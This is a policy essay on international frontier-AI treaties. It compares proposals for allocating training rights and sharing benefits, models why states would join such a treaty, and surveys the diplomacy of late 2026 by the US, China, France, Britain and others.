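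Certification would therefore be worth less over time. At first it would let a country's developers buy chips and compete at the frontier. Once the allied project had first claim on chips, a certified country outside it could expect enough only for smaller models. Belfield's reason is the rising cost of training. In 2024 he thought a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, was possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of chips. If he is right, most countries would lose only a right they could never have used, but France or India might think they could have used it.

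Both plans also depend on the chip suppliers acting together, and governments have begun to cooperate for other reasons. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It covers theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, and the security of ports, energy and computer networks. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands, where companies control some of the tightest bottlenecks in the chain, signed. A Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". The declaration is about security of supply, so developing countries outside the group have no obvious reason to welcome it.

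O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that needed a company for its defence might regulate it leniently. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips, and if it succeeds, the alliance will have less to withhold.

### One project, with shares for contributors

Forethought proposes a single project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless it approved, and it would approve only models that could not do much to automate AI research.

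Votes and profits would follow shares:

- The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.
- All countries "in good standing" would share the last 10%, half of it in equal amounts per country and half by population.

To be in good standing, a country must not have trained models above the limit without permission, or attacked a member.

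This structure comes from Intelsat. Its provisional agreement of 1964 gave the American company Comsat a 61% share, western Europe 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan 8.5% together. Later members could receive up to 17% in total, which would reduce the original shares in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could block them but could not make them alone.

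Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's share to how much it used the satellites, recalculated the shares every year, and limited any one member to 40% of the votes. The American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s as other countries made more international calls. Users also paid the same rate for the same service, which helped countries with little traffic.

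Forethought's proposal for a fixed American majority is closer to the 1964 agreement than to the permanent one. Forethought wants the majority fixed because it thinks the United States would otherwise refuse to join. If shares in the AI project instead followed use, countries with many users, such as India, could gain votes without having built anything.

Forethought's proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, such as releasing a model or deciding whether a country is in good standing. The United States would hold 52%, so it would need almost 15 points more, roughly the combined share of the other eight founders. But selling shares to companies could undo this protection. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary also requires agreement from two-thirds of the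 founders, so four of the nine could still block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, and the other founders would be wise to insist on it.

The shares for countries in good standing reflect both the equality of states and their populations. Suppose the project made $100 billion in profit in a year and all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified. India would get about $1 billion, or 70 cents per person, and Nauru about $27 million, or about $2,300 per person. Nauru would get about 3,300 times as much per person as India, but the gap would be much larger under equal shares per state. The United States would get $52 billion, although it would have paid for most of the project.

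Forethought concedes that its group of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to bring AGI under some international control. It does not choose the founders by contribution alone. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out so that China can more easily join later by buying shares.

### A second developer instead of a monopoly

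The plan by Abecassis and colleagues would create another developer without stopping the existing ones. They compare it with three other ways for a middle-sized economy to get frontier AI. Buying access to foreign models is cheap but leaves a country exposed to restrictions. Models that anyone can download are less risky, but they are less advanced, and their licences can limit how a government uses them. Meta's Llama licence, for example, bans most military uses. A national company costs a lot and would probably fall behind.

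The partners have some of the inputs for frontier AI development. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The European Union plans five computing centres with over 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. But in the dataset the blueprint uses, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of only 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, training one such model would have occupied all 79,000 for more than four months, leaving none for experiments.

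A licensing treaty could help this project or prevent it. If the treaty allocated twenty training runs according to existing capability, those G7 countries would together get about one, which would suit a joint developer. If it recognised only developers that had already trained a frontier model, the partnership would be too late to qualify.

The partnership might be useful to its members even if it never trained a leading model. Forethought lists the threat to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, among the ways other democracies could persuade the United States to share control. The threat works only if it is believable, so the members would have to buy chips and hire people. But a serious rival could also lead those ahead to hurry and take more risks.

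### What countries could receive instead

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most detailed account of what leading states could offer. It distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI.

| Form | Examples | What the supplier can take back |
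|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, rented computing, data, training for engineers | Rented computing, but not skills or chips it has delivered |
| Access | Apps, online connections to a model, models to download | An online service, but not a downloaded copy |
| Money | Cash, shares in AI companies, a development fund | Future payments |

They also describe three motives. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. Money may reach the people most in need directly, while access to AI helps only those who can get online, which 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa could do in 2023. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. Computing power and technical training serve this better than a subscription to a foreign model, but trained people may leave. By one 2022 estimate, only a fifth of AI researchers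 trained in India had stayed there.

The third motive is the self-interest of the countries that already lead in AI, which may share it to win support for safety rules, strengthen alliances or gain customers. If a country rents computing power, the donor can increase or withdraw the supply, which gives the donor flexibility but leaves the recipient with little independence. A donor might also forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or require it to use one company's data centres. Dennis and colleagues warn that such terms could leave the recipient less able to build its own technology.

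Some offers would also add little to what a country already has. In January 2025, ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine. If a treaty offered Brazil access to a service its people could already buy, Brazil would gain nothing in return for giving up a right. The ozone fund's rule that aid must be additional would be a sensible test, with negotiators comparing each offer to what the market would provide anyway.

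Dennis and colleagues note that promising states a share of the gains could discourage racing by making it less harmful to lose. They add that sharing the technology itself might instead bring a lagging state close enough to the front to start racing.

### When the leader no longer needs its partners

The main weakness of all these offers is that the recipient gives up its claim now and receives the benefits later. A leading state may need its partners at first for chips, engineers and political support. If its AI systems later supply much of what the partners provided, it has less reason to keep sharing the benefits with them.

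Suppose a leader promises its partners $5 billion a year for ten years if they stay out of frontier training and keep supplying parts. Their cooperation is worth $15 billion a year to the leader for the first four years and $2 billion a year after that. Over ten years, the leader gets cooperation worth $72 billion for $50 billion, so it has good reason to sign. But from the fifth year, it pays $5 billion a year for cooperation worth $2 billion. If it acts only from self-interest, it will stop paying then, and the partners will have received $20 billion of the promised $50 billion.

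A state may keep its word anyway, because other governments will remember if it doesn't and refuse the next deal. This often works between countries that expect to need one another, but it is less reassuring if the leader expects AI to make it so strong that it will rarely need anyone. Forethought's project promises not to use AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and that promise would be hardest to enforce when those countries most needed its protection. The arrangement is also provisional. Members would negotiate a permanent version within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and by then most of them might have little bargaining power left.

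Access would not solve this problem, because the supplier would still control the model. It chooses the model's values and can withdraw the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Under Forethought's draft treaty, only members have the right to buy advanced chips, so a non-member in good standing could not count on being able to build an alternative. Even downloaded models offer limited protection, as Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to push to end the release of the most capable ones.

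### Votes, shared custody and early payment

One of several remedies in the proposals is to give partners votes, as Forethought does. O'Keefe also wants procedures to check the more powerful members of his alliance. Votes let partners object before a decision instead of after it, but voting rights are themselves only a promise, and the country that hosts the computers could ignore the result.

Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder part of them, so that nobody could unlock the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

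These measures would make it harder, but not impossible, for one government to seize the project. A model in use has to be decrypted somewhere, if only inside the chips, and an insider might copy it there. A shutdown switch can stop a leading government from using AI alone but can't make it share the proceeds, and any of nine governments could use the switch to extort concessions from the others. Only the founders would have these protections. Chad would have no switch and no part of the weights, so it would depend on the founders to protect its interests.

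Early payment would protect states that have no such hold over the leader. In the example above, the leader could pay $12.5 billion a year for the first four years instead of $5 billion for ten. The partners would get the full $50 billion while their cooperation was still worth more than it cost.

But then the partners could take the money and start training. O'Keefe raises this danger for any benefit that a country could keep after leaving the alliance he proposes, such as chips or model weights. He wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without helping it break the agreement. This danger gives a leader reason to want the option of withdrawing what it gives, while a recipient wants benefits that nobody can take away.

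Power stations, fibre-optic cables and trained nurses suit both sides. They stay useful to the recipient if the leader breaks its promise, and they would help a recipient train a frontier model in secret far less than advanced chips would. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start funding basic digital infrastructure now, because it carries little risk. Chad has no prospect of training a frontier model, so an early payment of this kind could be worth more to it than a licence. Japan or Germany would be giving up a real chance to develop AI and could pay for their own cables, so they have good reason to demand votes and shared control of the switch as well.

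## Which allocations won wide membership, and why

An AI treaty can work only if the states whose restraint it needs join. A comparison of nine regimes shows that governments have accepted some very unequal rules and stayed away from some equal ones.

| Regime and rule | Who was left out | What they received | Penalty for staying out | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968): existing capability | States that had not tested a bomb before 1967 | Nuclear technology, and neighbours without bombs | Limits on nuclear trade | 191 parties |
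| Nuclear ban (2017): zero for everyone | Nobody | The same rule as everyone else | None | 75 parties |
| Satellite plan (1988): equal shares | Nobody, though most states could not launch a satellite | At least one orbital position each | No guaranteed position | Nearly every state |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997): past emissions | Nobody; developing states had no limits | Freedom to emit, and money for clean projects | None | Nearly every state, but not the United States |
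| Paris Agreement (2015): each state's own pledge | Nobody | Money and technology for poorer states | None | Nearly every state; the United States left in 2026 |
| Ozone treaty (1987): need | Nobody; rich states had to stop first | A ten-year delay, and money | Trade bans | Every UN member |
| COVAX (2020): population, then need | States without vaccine contracts of their own | Donated doses for up to 20% of their people | Loss of the doses | 182 countries |
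| Aviation (1944): safety competence | Countries that supervise airlines badly | Training, and a way to qualify later | Others need not accept their certificates | 193 states |
| Seabed (1982, revised 1994): mixed | States that could not pay for a mine | Reserved areas and a share of the income | No recognised claim to minerals | 169 states and the EU, but not the United States |

The American chip rule is missing because no country could join it or refuse to.

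Fairer rules have not always attracted more members. The NPT is the most unequal treaty in the table and has 191 parties, while the 2017 nuclear weapons ban treats every state alike and has 75. Wide membership is a poor measure of success. COVAX had 182 participants but delivered most of its vaccines late, and the Paris Agreement commits governments to little that they have not chosen themselves.

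Two of the treaties changed their terms after adoption, and their effect on membership is better evidence of why states join than a comparison of membership totals. The totals can't show cause, because the treaties cover different subjects and all of them survived long enough to attract members. China and India joined the ozone treaty within two years of its 1990 changes, which favoured poor states. The main industrial states except the United States joined the seabed treaty within three years of its 1994 revision, which favoured rich states. Both times, negotiators rewrote the terms for countries that could have undermined the treaty by staying out.

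### When joining pays

A state joins a treaty if it expects to be better off inside than outside. Economists call this the participation condition. In symbols, a state joins if

*b* + *m* − *c* > *f* − *t*

Here *b* is what the state gains from the treaty as a member, *m* is any payment it receives, and *c* is what it loses through its own restraint. If it stayed out, *f* is what it would still gain from other countries' restraint, and *t* is the trade it would lose.

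The free benefit *f* is the main difficulty. The economist Scott Barrett showed in "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) that it can keep a treaty very small, even when everyone would gain from a large one. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 3.5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten take part, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But any one of them would leave, because it would then get 9 from the others' restraint while losing nothing.

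The same is true with five members, since each gets 1.5 and could get 4 by leaving. Members stop leaving only when four remain. Each then gets 0.5, and if one left, the other three would quit too, because each would be giving up 3.5 to gain 3.

Trade bans can change this result. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each country loses 0.5 for every country on the other side. If eight countries have joined, a ninth gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it joins, and then the tenth does too. But if only six have joined, a seventh gets 2 by joining and 3 by staying out. The ban therefore attracts new members only once most countries have joined. When every country has joined, the ban causes no losses because there are no outsiders.

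This is one reason many treaties take effect only after enough important countries have ratified them. The ozone treaty needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals.

Payments, by contrast, depend on some countries caring about the problem more than others do. In the example with ten identical countries, each would rather leave than subsidise a neighbour. Suppose instead that three rich members each gain 3 from every country's restraint. A poor country that joins loses 2.5, the cost of its restraint minus its own benefit, but the three rich members together gain 9. They could pay it 3, which more than covers its loss, and keep 6. Rich countries were in roughly this position on ozone, and they could afford to pay.

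The participation condition for an AI treaty would be much easier to meet for Chad than for the United States. Chad would give up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models, so it might sign for a modest payment. The United States would give up a great deal. A treaty could therefore gain 150 members quickly while restraining hardly any of them. The share of the world's AI compute under its rules would be a better measure of its reach than the number of signatures.

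AI may also differ from carbon in how much it matters if one country stays out of a treaty. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett distinguishes problems like climate change, where every country's effort adds to the total, from problems like smallpox, where the last infected country can reinfect all the others. If a single careless training run could cause a catastrophe, AI would be more like smallpox. A state that stayed out would then benefit little from the treaty, so it would have more reason to join, but only if it believed that every other capable state would join too.

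### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, model this choice for two rival powers. Each power values an equal treaty at 1. Winning a race to advanced AI is worth *W*, the race has a chance *d* of ending in catastrophe for both, and the leader has a chance *p* of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth zero, the same as catastrophe. The value of racing is then

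*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*

The leader joins if this is less than 1. For example, Aarne and Petrie set *W* to 1.5 and *d* to 10%. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the danger would be greater without coordination. At these values, the leader joins only if its chance of winning is below 74%.

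They add that joining could still suit a leader with an 80% chance "given plausible values". This is true for some values, but not for the ones in their example.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing at an 80% chance of winning | Would the leader join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | No |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | Yes |
| 1.3 | 10% | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | No |
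| 2 | 40% | 0.96 | Yes |

If the value of winning, *W*, is 1.5, the leader joins when it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. If it puts that chance at 10%, it joins when *W* is below about 1.39.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe probably overstates the treaty's appeal. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If the leader valued defeat at 0.3, the value of racing in the second row would rise from 0.96 to just over 1, and the leader would refuse the treaty.

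The leader's own estimate of the danger is the one that counts, and it may be much lower than the researchers'. President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at zero would value racing at 1.2 in the first row.

The size of the American lead also affects whether Washington would prefer a treaty to racing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Washington thought such a short lead gave it only an even chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.68, less than an equal treaty. Treasury Secretary Bessent believes China's chips are many years behind, which would make racing more attractive.

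The technical design of a treaty can also affect whether states sign. If inspectors detect forbidden training but the chips do not block it, a state that cheats gains only a short head start, because its rival can respond at once. A stricter design has the chips themselves block forbidden work, but a state that secretly bypassed the lock could then race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie think this danger may make governments less willing to accept the stricter design.

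### What the others could offer

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing country could win over a reluctant leader with concessions, but they give no examples. In the first row of the table, the concessions would have to raise the treaty's value to the leader from 1 to just over 1.08.

One concession to the leading power is a larger share of the licences. If two powers would otherwise split twenty training runs equally, the leader might get twelve. Other states could offer the leader a larger share of licence fees, guaranteed access to their markets, or a permanent seat on the governing council like the one reserved for the United States under the seabed treaty.

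China could offer a lasting guarantee of mineral supply, which could be worth a lot to Washington. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026.

The weaker power, with a 20% chance of winning, values racing at only 0.27, so it would need much less. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two powers could transfer value freely and that the treaty was worth 2 in total. Any deal that gave the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 would leave both better off than racing. The participation condition rules out an equal split in this case but still allows a wide range of deals. It also leaves out the other 190 or so states, whose people would bear part of the risk.

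Finke argues that a government is more likely to sign a treaty if it can withdraw when its view of AI changes, and recommends four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. About 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Short notice mostly helps states that have their own chips. Chad could leave as easily as the United States, but it would have no chips to train AI with, and if the United States left, Chad would have only four months to prepare.

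States that are behind in AI could gain some leverage if AI chips needed regular software updates approved by several governments. Aarne and Petrie note that a group with the power to refuse an update could demand a fairer share of the benefits or stricter safety rules. It could also use that power to extort everyone else. They suggest that chips without a current update could fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, so that a dispute over frontier research would not shut down a hospital's systems.

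### Legitimacy and fairness

A state may join a regime because it benefits from membership and still deny that the regime has any right to rule it. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane examine that right in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. It can have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as when a licensing body makes good rules that nobody respects or wins respect through propaganda.

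Buchanan and Keohane hold institutions to standards lower than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions in order to cooperate. An institution must not violate the most basic human rights, must provide benefits that people could not get without it, and must broadly do what it claims to do. Democratic states must continue to consent to it. It must also give outsiders enough information to challenge its performance and goals.

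By these standards, unequal licences would not in themselves make an AI regime illegitimate. The regime could let only five states train frontier models if that made everyone safer and the five kept their promises. The NPT does well on benefits but less well on doing what it claims, given the lack of progress on disarmament. An AI regime that promised poor countries access but failed to deliver it would have the same weakness.

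Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue in "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022) that legitimate global governance needs at least a democratic minimum, which much existing AI governance does not meet. They object that discussions of AI governance concentrate on good outcomes and neglect how people reach decisions. By that standard, an agreement between Washington and Beijing that made the whole world safer would still fall short if the people it affected had no say.

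Buchanan and Keohane's standard is easier to meet while governments are still far from global democracy, and a quick agreement between two powers might be better than a slow one among 193 states. But Erman and Furendal identify a weakness in a two-power agreement, which is that the two governments could later change it without involving any other state.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. Those that take part disagree about the danger. In an interview with Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in developing countries see the risks differently from the few countries that lead AI development. A government that considers the danger remote and worries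 most about exclusion will give a regime little credit for protecting it from that danger.

### Does fairness change minds?

Evidence on whether fairness increases support comes mostly from climate policy. For "Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design" (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States which of two hypothetical agreements they preferred. The agreements varied at random in their cost to households, how countries would divide the cost, how many countries would join, who would monitor them and the penalty for breaking the rules. Because these features varied independently, Bechtel and Scheve could estimate the effect of each one.

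People preferred climate agreements that divided costs by a familiar principle of fairness, such as sharing them according to each country's emissions. They also preferred agreements that were cheaper, included more countries and had a small penalty for missing targets. Household cost had a larger effect on support than the way countries divided the burden. People in all four countries reacted similarly, although general support for climate action varied.

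This suggests that voters care about fairness but will accept only limited costs for it, and that wide membership can create support as well as result from it, because people are more willing to make sacrifices when others do. The survey is clearly limited as evidence about an AI treaty. All four countries are rich, so the results don't show how voters would react in countries that would get no licence. It is also easier to prefer a hypothetical agreement than to pay for a real one.

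Negotiators seem to use fairness more selectively. For "On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations" (2010), Andreas Lange, Andreas Löschel and colleagues surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world. They asked which fairness rules different countries and regions supported, and compared the answers with what each rule would cost those countries. Costs largely explained the answers. Respondents thought governments tended to support the rules that were cheapest for them, but they judged their own side's motives more generously.

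An AI treaty would probably produce the same pattern. India would have reason to argue for allocation by population, the United States for allocation by existing capability, and Nauru for equal shares for each state. A negotiator's speech about justice is therefore weak evidence of what would persuade their government to sign.

The two studies are compatible. Self-interested negotiators cite fairness because voters and other governments respond to it, so they have to choose a principle that those voters and governments could accept. This limits what governments can ask for. The United States could defend a share based on its investment in data centres, but it would have trouble naming any principle that gave it all twenty runs.

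People also turn down deals that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, which economists have studied since 1982, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many players refuse offers below about a fifth of the total. Governments have advisers and more at stake, so they may behave differently. Still, a leading state that offered other states the least they would rationally accept would risk refusal.

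### How much power and payments explain

A sceptic could argue that fairness has no independent effect on whether states join. On this view, powerful states get the terms they want, states that could cause trouble receive payments, and everyone else signs because refusing would achieve nothing. Much of the record fits, including the NPT's protection of existing arsenals and the changes to the ozone and seabed treaties.

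The equal shares in the satellite plan do not show that governments will make a major concession solely because it is fair. Nauru received an orbital position it had no power to demand, but small states had votes at the conference, and the leading countries gave up little because the plan left out the busiest frequencies.

India's refusal to join the NPT and the American refusal to join the revised seabed treaty are harder to explain this way, but each has another explanation. India had a nuclear-armed rival, and a minority of senators could block the seabed treaty even if it suited the United States as a whole.

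Fairness has a clearer effect after states join, as in the resistance to stricter NPT inspections that Tannenwald describes. Membership counts don't show this effect. For AI, it could matter more than membership, because dangerous methods will change and inspectors will need new powers every few years, which states that joined under pressure may refuse to grant.

Power and payments therefore explain most of who joins, and perceived fairness helps explain how much members will agree to later. Fairness can also help negotiators choose among the many deals that satisfy everyone's participation condition. In the earlier example, the leader could get anything from 1.08 to 1.73. If it took 1.7, the other side would be only slightly better off than in a race, and a small change in its prospects could lead it to withdraw.

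### The position at the end of 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross specified levels of capability. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but none from Latin America or South Asia.

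*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the twenty governments' statement on oversight is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. India did not sign either, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (The Indian Express). Signing required very little of the signatories, since few of them have a frontier developer to restrain. They said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but did not propose how to share those benefits or the right to train frontier models.

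The Indian Express article recommends a small expert body for technical work and a forum open to every state for legitimacy, as the UN has done for cyber security. It points out that the UN's rules for cyberspace are still voluntary after two decades, and proposes making a few duties binding from the start, including advance notice of large training runs.

France followed in November with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its supporters to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

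The United States and China have been talking instead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a summit in September, they agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. He also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both views fit the participation condition, because a confident leader gives up little by talking, compared with what it would lose by accepting limits.

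Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The understanding does not limit AI development. At the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

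Some developers want common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers move to each new level of capability only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The company wants these standards to be shared partly because careful developers would otherwise lose ground to careless ones, so shared standards are a participation condition for companies. The proposal resembles the principle of safety competence, but it does not cover how many developers should qualify or what countries without such a developer should receive.

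On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Charter" on keeping AI under human control. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes four aims: the ability to intervene when systems go wrong, openness about risks and incidents, independent testing, and beneficial use. The charter is still a proposal, and Britain does not intend it to stop AI development.

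The G20 includes the United States, China and India, whose leaders did not sign the September statement. But 15 of the 20 countries whose leaders did sign, including Kenya, Norway and Singapore, are not G20 members in their own right. A charter negotiated in the G20 could involve the states with most of the chips but give most of the world's governments no direct vote on its terms.
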